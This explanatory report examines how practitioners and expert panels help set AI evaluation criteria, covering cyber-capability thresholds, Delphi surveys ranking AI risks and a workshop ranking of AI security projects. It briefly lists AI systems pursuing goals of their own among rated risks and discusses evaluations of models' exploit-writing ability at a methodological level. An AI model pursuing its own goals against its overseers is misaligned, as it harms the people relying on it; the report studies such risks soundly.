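# Consulting security and risk practitioners to set evaluation criteria for AI systems: methods and limits

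## What practitioners are asked to decide about AI evaluations

AI companies, government institutes and independent laboratories test AI systems for abilities that could cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. Someone must first decide which harms to look for, which tests to include, how much weight to give each one and what result is good enough. A written answer to any of these questions is an evaluation criterion. Those who write the criteria often consult practitioners, people whose job is to secure systems or manage risk rather than to study AI.

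The answers matter because several leading AI companies have published safety frameworks in which a result above a stated threshold triggers stronger safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require such frameworks. They also found that the companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification.

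Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. A benchmark is one tool for evaluation, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. However, the terms are not used consistently. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. A practitioner who approves "an evaluation" may therefore have approved a list of questions or an entire testing programme.

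A hazard is a possible source of harm, while a risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A model that writes working attack code is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who can access the model, how often the code works and what it would break. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes writing on AI for often treating hazard, risk and threat as interchangeable, although the fields that coined the terms distinguish them. A threshold is the test result at which a system passes, fails or triggers further action.

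### From a worry to a test

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its staff worry that the model could help an attacker find flaws in software. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from the security firm Pattern Labs, describes how to turn such a worry into a test. The process starts with the decision the test is meant to inform, such as whether to release the model or whether to limit access to vetted customers. The company also needs to know whether experts will interpret the result or a pass mark will decide automatically. If nobody has settled these questions, the test may well measure something that doesn't affect any decision.

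The next step is a threat model, which is a statement of who might do what with the model's help, followed by a risk scenario, which adds particulars such as the class of target and the time frame. Meta's published framework contains a scenario that fits the example, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it. In this scenario, the model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software, quickly or for much less than the black-market price, when expert human teams would need a month or more on average to find and exploit them. This wording already settles several choices, such as leaving out obscure and badly maintained software and measuring difficulty in experts' time.

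The evaluators derive a capability from the scenario. Most attacks need several capabilities, and Gekker and colleagues advise picking those that would make a critical difference by removing a bottleneck for the attacker, doing the hardest part of the work, or letting the attacker operate on a much larger scale. Here the capability is vulnerability research, the systematic search for security weaknesses.

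Then someone has to build a task. A common design gives the model a program with a flaw and hides text that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. Gekker and colleagues show how hard it is to make such a task a valid test. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember the solution. If the flaw is newer but public, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have it, so the task no longer resembles the scenario.

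The score comes from running the task many times. ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026, contains 898 instances, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). In each one, the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to extend it into a working exploit. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), reports 157 successes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or roughly 17% and 13%, with the deployed safety filters switched off. These figures are little help with the company's original worry about whether its model could *find* flaws, because ExploitGym starts from a flaw that somebody has already found.

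Even with a better-matched task, a score of 17% is not enough to tell whether a model is dangerous. Gekker and colleagues point out that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model. In their worked example, which concerns software developers attacking critical infrastructure from the inside, they set the threshold at damaging code that works 10% of the time. At that success rate, an insider who gets one attempt before an alarm goes off has a 10% chance of succeeding. An attacker who can retry unnoticed has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

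### Five points at which judgement enters

The chain calls for judgement at five points: scope, choice of tests, weights, thresholds and revision.

Scope covers which harms, attackers and systems to consider, and companies have set it differently. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold, although the company still tested for cyber capabilities, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had one. Amazon's framework covers a moderately skilled attacker, while part of Microsoft's covers a low-skilled one. Jackson and colleagues think that the frameworks focus too much on novel and spectacular attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones. Scope also includes whether to test a model alone or the product around it. At a 2025 conference panel covered in ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort*, Google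 DeepMind's head of security, John Flynn, said that models' rankings on an internal attack-resistance leaderboard did not always match the risks they showed inside real applications.

Even after everyone has agreed on the scope, the choice of tests can change an evaluation's findings. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem by using five nonpublic software environments, including some with flaws that they had privately disclosed and that nobody had yet patched. They scored models on repairing flaws as well as exploiting them. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. After the first exploit was stopped, a different one got through in 92 of 524 later test intervals, though the intervals were not independent of one another. An evaluator who ran only the attack tests would have learned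 nothing about how the models help defenders. Somebody also has to decide whether that help should count in a model's favour. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the detection of vulnerabilities as its example of an ability that is both desirable and dangerous.

Combining several scores into one requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose one model finds 60% of the flaws in a set of web applications and 10% of those in operating-system kernels, while a second finds 20% and 40%. With equal weights, the first model looks more dangerous, scoring 35% against 30%. If kernel flaws count three times as much, because a kernel flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine, the first model scores 22.5% and the second 35%. The same kind of choice arises within a single task when a model completes nine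 steps of an attack but fails the tenth. Gekker and colleagues suggest all-or-nothing scoring when the concern is autonomous AI attackers, and partial credit when the concern is human attackers, who could complete the remaining steps themselves.

For thresholds, the companies' own wording shows how much remains open. Jackson and colleagues collected these lines, among others, in January 2026:

| Company | What the model must do to cross the line (abridged) | Number in the wording |
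|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Amazon | Give material uplift, beyond public tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find and exploit new, high-value flaws | None |
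| Meta | Find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a long time | One month or more |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure | At least tenfold |

"Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from a model. Jackson and colleagues object to qualifiers such as "material" and "sufficient" because two honest readers can disagree about them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same complaint about "meaningful uplift" in biology. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped the figure. Anterola and colleagues add that the same capability could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's concerns what a model can do and Google DeepMind's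 concerns the harm that would follow.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to the threat model, and clear enough that experts who look at the results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want disagreements about the threshold to be argued out during design, not when a finished model is waiting for release, so they prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds. Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm instead. The two positions are closer than they sound. A capability threshold is easier to check, but the only reason to set it at one level rather than another is an estimate, however rough, of the harm beyond it.

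Evaluation criteria for AI soon need revising, which is easy to forget. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review led from the US standards agency NIST, conclude that by November 2026 AI agents could find and confirm real vulnerabilities with expert precision and without human intervention, and that this held for models whose weights anyone can download. A criterion that asks only whether a model can find flaws unaided therefore no longer separates one leading model from another. A threshold can also shift while its wording stays the same. Amazon's threshold counts uplift beyond what public tools already give. Lbath and colleagues estimate that the first downloadable system able to find flaws unaided with expert precision came about 14 months after the first system of any kind. Once public tools have caught up, a new model with the same ability provides less extra uplift and may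 fall below the threshold, even though attackers can do just as much damage with it. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Someone has to decide whether to measure uplift against a fixed baseline or a moving one.

### Why better measurement does not settle these points

An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who have only, say, a search engine. It can measure how much more a novice manages with the model's help, but not how much more is too much. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines the detection of melanoma, a skin cancer, and finds that the choice of metrics, the balance between them, the measuring procedure and the acceptance threshold each carry assumptions about which errors and harms are acceptable. Data alone cannot determine, for instance, how many needless biopsies are acceptable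 to avoid one missed cancer.

Comparing one test with another has a similar limit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a test can be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less reliable about another. They argue that when the evidence is incomplete, deciding whether the difference matters takes a normative judgement, meaning one about what ought to count. Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no widely agreed criteria for separating acceptable from intolerable risk.

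### Who knows what

Practitioners know things that a model's developer may not. They have seen which step of an attack criminals find hard, what an outage costs, and whether a warning arrives in a form people can act on. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing institute (UK AISI), says that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors, and that evaluators need domain experts to check whether a harmless stand-in task represents the harmful one.

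Anthropic reported thousands of high- and critical-severity findings by its model, but according to Lbath and colleagues, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, saw mostly low- and medium-severity ones. The researchers' figures suggest that both accounts were partly right, or at least that neither was complete. The share of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The number of disclosures more than doubled in 2026, yet the time from report to fix did not noticeably change. Repair time matters to anyone setting a threshold because finding a flaw does little for a defender until someone fixes it.

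Practitioners' knowledge also has gaps and goes out of date. In 2025 the same curl maintainer found most AI-written reports invalid, but in 2026 he described a high volume of good ones. A panel that consulted him in 2025 would have heard an accurate account that was soon outdated. Practitioners may not know how much a model's score depends on the prompts and tools that testers give it, or how training data can leak into a test. Data scientists, in turn, can be unfamiliar with security. Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia told the conference panel that when he brings up the basic security principle of separating a system's instructions from its data, data scientists reply that the model does not work like that at all.

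The choice of whom to consult matters because each group knows different things. Security practitioners know attacks and defences. Risk managers know how to compare different kinds of risk and document which ones an organisation will accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces this routine in safety engineering, from identifying hazards to setting an acceptable level of risk. AI researchers know which conclusions a score can support. Affected people, such as a patient whose operation is postponed by a ransomware attack, may know none of this, but they bear the harm, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites recent work urging evaluators to consider whom a system affects most. An expert can estimate how likely such a postponement is, but it is much less clear that the expert can say what likelihood is acceptable. Many practitioners also work for companies with a stake in the answer,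 so the industry could shape the standard meant to judge it, a problem known as capture.

Organisers consult these groups in four main ways. A one-off panel answers set questions for a single study, sometimes in repeated anonymous rounds known as the Delphi method. A workshop brings people together to talk, as when NIST hosted government institutes and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations emerged. A standing consortium of member organisations, such as MLCommons, writes criteria or benchmarks and keeps them up to date. Open votes and public comment let anyone respond. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gave the public until 31 March 2026 to comment on draft guidance, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) was one of the replies.

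## Rating risks in anonymous rounds

The Delphi method collects judgements from a group of experts without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answers again. After a few rounds, the organisers report a statistic, such as the median, as the group's answer.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In their first study, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs,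 and their last from 167 to 360. The work stayed secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Nobody could check the panel's answer, which is still typical of the method. Khodyakov (2023) notes that expert consensus often stands in for empirical evidence where none exists.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, matches three features of the method to three faults of meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, who often talk the most without knowing the most. Feedback controlled by the organisers cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests instead of the question. Combining answers statistically eases the pressure to conform, because the organisers can compute a median even when participants disagree.

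Dalkey tested the Delphi method in 1968 on students, using almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions and face-to-face groups on 7, a difference that chance could explain. In another, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 8 questions after anonymous feedback and further away on 4. When the same people then talked in small groups, the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 8. These results favor anonymous rounds, but the evidence is fairly thin and comes from questions with known answers. Sackman concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

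### From recruitment to the final round

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. These categories come from an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists.

Organisers who recruit only people they know get the views of one circle. To avoid this, Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals; asked participants for nominations; opened a public form to volunteers; and approached people through professional networks. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. The panel had 272 people from 37 countries. The researchers could track responses from the 826 people invited through the database or nominations,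 of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about AI more than other experts do. The same could be true of the invited people who completed it.

Practitioners made up only part of this panel. MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions risk and governance practitioners from financial services and other large companies. But of the 227 experts whose type of employer the study lists, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies.

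In the first round, in September 2025, experts rated the risks and could add written reasons. Nobody had seen anyone else's answers, so an eminent expert or early respondent could not influence the others' initial ratings.

For severity, each expert spread 100 points over five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points are probabilities in percent for the next five years. If one expert puts 50 points each on substantial and severe, and the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the average severity is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If another expert gives the five levels 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points, the average is also 3.5, but this expert sees a 30% chance of catastrophe where the first sees none. A single rating from 1 to 5 would not show that difference.

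Before revising their answers in October and November, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, anonymous comments from other participants, and summaries of those comments written with help from a language model. Leaving out names makes people less likely to defer to status. The comments also help people notice when they have understood a question differently and some of their disagreement is about wording. One expert who was rating unequal performance across groups concluded from two colleagues' remarks that the survey was vague about whether "harm" meant total harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them from getting a transplant. It was unclear whether to compare the formula with a better blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover.

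The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but probably also made it easier to leave them unchanged. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), the same Helmer who had worked on the bomb study, describes a version that puts more pressure on people to agree. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers must defend it or reconsider. Dissenters' reasons are useful, but an expert who is alone and right may find it easier to give in than to justify the answer. Anonymity removes the pressure of other people in the room, but seeing the group's median can still influence participants.

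A stopping rule keeps organisers from running rounds until they like the answer. *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, a plan for writing reporting guidelines, ends the survey once the ratings show both consensus and stability. Other organisers fix a maximum number of rounds. *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse* allowed three, on the grounds that more would tire people and that answers rarely change after the third. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that most of the convergence in RAND's experiments came between the first and second rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds.

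### Counting agreement

Organisers should also decide what counts as agreement before they see the answers. Health researchers, who use Delphi heavily, have no standard rule. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 studies, of which 81% required a certain percentage of the panel to agree, usually 70%, 75% or 80%. The studies differed on whether neighbouring points on the scale count as the same answer. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of reviews of Delphi studies, includes one review in which the required percentage ranged from 20% to 100%. In three of the reviews, fewer than half of the studies had defined consensus in advance.

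Saeri and colleagues applied a stricter rule to two other sets of ratings, in which experts scored from 1 to 5 how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. For consensus, at least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to equal it. The study's supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%, and the difference can change whether a set of ratings counts as consensus, as these invented sets of ten ratings show.

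| Ten ratings | Median | Within one point | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5 | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5 | 90% | 60% | No (yes if the figure is 50%) |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 | 5 | 80% | 70% | No |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 100% | 40% | No |

The second row differs from the first only in that one expert chose 4 instead of 5, but that is enough to lose the consensus. Under a simple rule that 80% of the panel must choose 4 or 5, the top three rows would all have passed.

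In the study, 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, against 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable and disagree about the middling cases. They may well be right, but the consensus rule could account for some of the contrast. Ten ratings can have a median of 5 only if at least six of them are 5s, which nearly meets the 60% requirement already, whereas a median of 3 requires no such agreement. The rule is looser in the middle in one respect, since ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all lie within one point of 3, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is real.

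A panel can also reach consensus because dissenting experts leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If the two experts who chose 2 in the third row drop out, all eight remaining ratings lie within one point of the median, and seven of them equal it.

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide for health researchers, lists holidays, long questionnaires and long gaps between rounds among the causes of dropout. *Developmental Strategy and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification (MIC)* cites the handbook for the view that a response of around 80% from each group is acceptable. In the AI study, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds, a loss of 21% overall, or about 11% from each round to the next if the losses were even. *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance* describes a panel with a higher dropout rate, which went from ten members to eight and then seven,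 and mentions third-round response rates elsewhere as low as 16%.

The 80% figure is only a convention, though, and losing even a tenth of a panel distorts the results if everyone who left held the same view. The midwifery researchers planned a more direct check, comparing the earlier scores of those who left with the scores of those who stayed. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* proposes inviting people who missed one round to rejoin for the next, to reduce the chance of false consensus.

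Panel members can genuinely agree and still be wrong. In Dalkey's experiments, groups whose answers were closer together tended to be more accurate, but the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. The errors were also larger than random scatter would produce, presumably because group members shared misconceptions, which more rounds will not remove.

### What the 272 experts answered

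For severity, Saeri and colleagues reported averages instead of applying their consensus rule, because each answer was a spread of probabilities rather than a single rating. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity if organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risk. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

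| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

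"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10%. Saeri and colleagues note that a chance this high would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

The order within the top five means very little. Average severity differs by only 0.05 points between the first and fifth risks, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap heavily. An organisation that funded tests for only the top three would be basing that choice mostly on random variation in the ratings.

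The intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and concede that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Readers also cannot combine the figures into one probability. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the risks are probably correlated, and nobody asked the experts for the combined probability.

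With mitigation, average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralization. It was at least 5% for all 24 risks.

Mitigation lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about 10 percentage points. However, risks that start high have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate this effect from a real difference in how treatable the risks are. They also kept the description of mitigation short to avoid anchoring people on a figure such as a share of GDP, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a licensing law.

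The panel gave AI users and affected members of the public median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is exposed, since that is a question of fact. Disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. If two experts differ on whether a cloud provider should be responsible for what its customers' AI agents do, more rounds may clarify their reasons without bringing them closer to agreement.

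### How the design shaped the answers

Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields. This keeps out uninformed answers, but each risk had a different panel, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 163 for lack of transparency. When environmental harm stays at 12% after mitigation and another risk does not, the difference may partly reflect who chose environmental harm as their specialty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects.

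A separate question avoided this problem by showing all 24 risks to everyone and asking for the three that worried them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that some risks outside people's own fields may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible because the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and neither is among the scale's ten areas of harm, which include deaths, money, privacy and democratic norms. The scale also did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign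 that it is unimportant.

When six experts piloted a draft of the scale while thinking aloud, they objected that its $10 billion floor for "catastrophic" financial losses was too low, since some risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the floor to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One expert wrote that even with mitigation it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. That amount falls in the gap if counted yearly but reaches the catastrophic floor if added up over five years.

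Averaging the levels from 1 to 5 adds a further distortion because it treats every step as equal. The monetary floor rises a hundredfold from "substantial" to "severe" and a thousandfold from "severe" to "catastrophic". A fall of 0.4 points could therefore mean a small or an enormous reduction in expected losses, depending on which levels the experts moved their points between. This probably makes the chance of catastrophe the more useful figure, although it depends even more directly on where the researchers set the floor.

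Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. Two of the many co-authors work for the bank, but Saeri and colleagues state that no author with competing interests took part in design or analysis, and they report no changes made at the bank's request. The funder's review of the design still deserves attention, because the choice of a floor or a list of harms could change the results this much.

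### From ranked harms to tests

The ranking is most useful to evaluation designers for deciding scope. It gives them a reason to look at weapons and cyberattacks before, say, toxic content, and the experts' written comments may suggest initial scenarios. It does not show which harms a test can detect. Competitive dynamics is tied for the highest average severity, but it describes companies and states racing one another, which no set of prompts can measure. The same is true of most of what the study means by power centralization.

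Even the testable categories are too broad to build a task from. For example, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with a downloaded model. A task designer would still need a threat model for one or the other.

The percentages make poor weights, too. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities includes skill at cyberattacks, so a designer who weighted tests by the chance of catastrophe would count that skill under two headings. The percentages can't serve as thresholds either, because a figure of 21% concerns the whole world's use of AI up to 2030 and doesn't correspond to any score for an individual model. The experts also gave their answers in the autumn of 2025, before the advances in finding software flaws that Lbath and colleagues describe.

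Organisers could instead ask a panel about the tests themselves. Under the plan for the drug-trial guidelines, an item goes on the checklist automatically if at least 70% of respondents rate it 7 or higher out of 9. This rule would be easy to apply here. A panel of security practitioners could rate forty candidate hacking tasks this way, and their judgement of whether a task resembles a real attack would be useful. But even if 90% of them thought a task realistic, this would not establish that a model's score on it predicts damage. That would require comparing the scores with what attackers manage to do with the models.

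## Turning workshop scores into a ranked list

After a panel has rated a long list of candidates, the rule for turning the ratings into a ranking can matter as much as the ratings themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks projects that could make AI systems more secure, and it includes enough of the working to show how. The project came mainly from RAND and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a security firm that discloses that it sells some of the services the paper recommends. Two of the highly ranked projects would produce evaluation criteria, namely protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. An organiser could use the same arithmetic to rank candidate tests.

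### From five interviews to 68 projects

The researchers invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews, and five took part: two from government, one from industry and two from nonprofits. Nobody recorded the interviews, and two researchers reviewed the notes for recurring ideas. These ideas informed a preliminary list of 60 projects, so a few people had a large influence on what the later panel saw first.

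Fourteen experts then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed additional projects and the researchers merged duplicates, which left a final list of 68. Each participant rated the projects' importance individually, from 1 to 5, and could leave some blank. They then discussed their reasons in small groups. A Delphi panel would have rated the projects again after such a discussion, but the published method describes no second rating.

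Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, scored how much effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources from roughly the past five years and counted the existing efforts aimed at each project. They left out student projects, hackathon demonstrations and concept papers that nobody had implemented. The three results went into one formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

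The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula assumes that a fourth will contribute a quarter of the total value. Gekker and colleagues chose this equal split because they had no information about how much each group was likely to achieve.

The researchers published two lists, the ten most important projects and the ten most cost-effective. The second list omits audit protocols, which had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, but appear only in the list of important projects. To reach eighteen different priorities after removing overlaps and merging three projects about sharing information, the researchers added background checks for staff, which ranked eleventh on cost-effectiveness. The appendix explains this, but someone who read only the summary would not know that an auditing project came second.

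### What a 5 is worth

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers replaced the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If seven people rate a project 4 and three rate it 5, the ordinary average is 4.3. With the new scores, the average is (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37, and the three 5s account for 30 of the 37 points.

Gekker and colleagues took these values from the scoring guide, which described each score in words. If the guide described a 5 as roughly ten times as important as a 4, an ordinary average would lose part of what participants meant. But if some participants treated it as a normal five-point scale, the remapping attributes to them a judgement they didn't make. The appendix doesn't reproduce the guide's wording, so it is hard to tell which is closer to what happened.

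For each of the ten projects with the highest importance scores, only one set of ratings fits the published average and standard deviation. The table shows these reconstructed ratings. None of the ten projects received a 1.

| Project | Raters | 5s | 4s | 3s | 2s | Remapped average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
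| Government intelligence for AI companies | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 42.73 | 4.36 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 11 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 41.00 | 4.09 |
| Public-private partnerships | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 38.50 | 4.17 |
| Infrastructure for sharing incident information | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 37.89 | 4.00 |
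| Audit protocols | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 36.83 | 3.83 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 13 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 35.54 | 4.00 |
| Provable limits on AI actions | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 35.20 | 4.10 |

The deterrence strategy, a US policy for responding when another state steals or sabotages AI systems, ranked first. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it, ranked fourth. But confidential computing has the highest ordinary average score of the ten, and the deterrence strategy ties for seventh. All eleven people who rated confidential computing gave it a 4 or 5, while three of the nine who rated the deterrence strategy gave it a 3 or lower.

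The remapping in effect ranks projects by the share of raters who gave them a 5. Sorting the table by that share alone produces the published order, apart from ties. This rule is defensible if the aim is to find projects that might matter enormously, but it gives almost no weight to the difference between a 2 and a 3. It also makes the ranking sensitive to single votes. When one of *n* raters changes a 4 to a 5, the score rises by 90/*n* points, or 10 points for a project with nine raters. First and tenth place are only 11.7 points apart. One such change would have moved the infrastructure for sharing incident information from seventh place to first, and changing one 5 to a 4 would have moved the deterrence strategy from first to seventh.

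Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the remapping may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the estimates sensitive to individual judgements. The remapping also distorts the standard deviation, the usual measure of disagreement. In their example of seven 4s and three 5s, it is 0.48 on the original scale and 43.5 on the new one. They therefore measured disagreement on the original scale and showed it in the ranking tables as shades of pink instead of numbers. The top-ranked strategy, deterrence, has the most disagreement of the ten on that scale.

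Economists have argued over a similar problem in surveys of happiness. The answers are ordered categories, and nobody knows how far apart the categories are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that changing the assumed distances while keeping the order can almost always reverse which of two groups is happier on average. A reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, derived a test for whether such a change can reverse a regression result.

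Some projects in the table rank ahead of others under any set of values that increase with the rating. For example, intelligence for AI companies ranks ahead of permission frameworks because it has the same share of 5s, a larger share of ratings at 4 or above, and no 2s. This kind of comparison settles 27 of the 45 pairs among the ten projects. The other 18 depend on the chosen values, and eight of those involve the deterrence strategy. Most of the order is therefore fairly secure, but first place is not. With the other values unchanged, the deterrence strategy overtakes confidential computing only if a 5 is worth at least 48.5.

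### Dividing by effort and existing work

The cost-effectiveness ranking has a different weakness. Each score is importance divided by effort and existing work. The top entry, a hub of security guides and training materials, has an average importance of 8.75 and a score of 2.29, so its denominator must be about 3.8. Confidential computing has an importance of 42.73 and a score of 0.02. That score is rounded from a value between 0.015 and 0.025, so the denominator lies between roughly 1,700 and 2,850.

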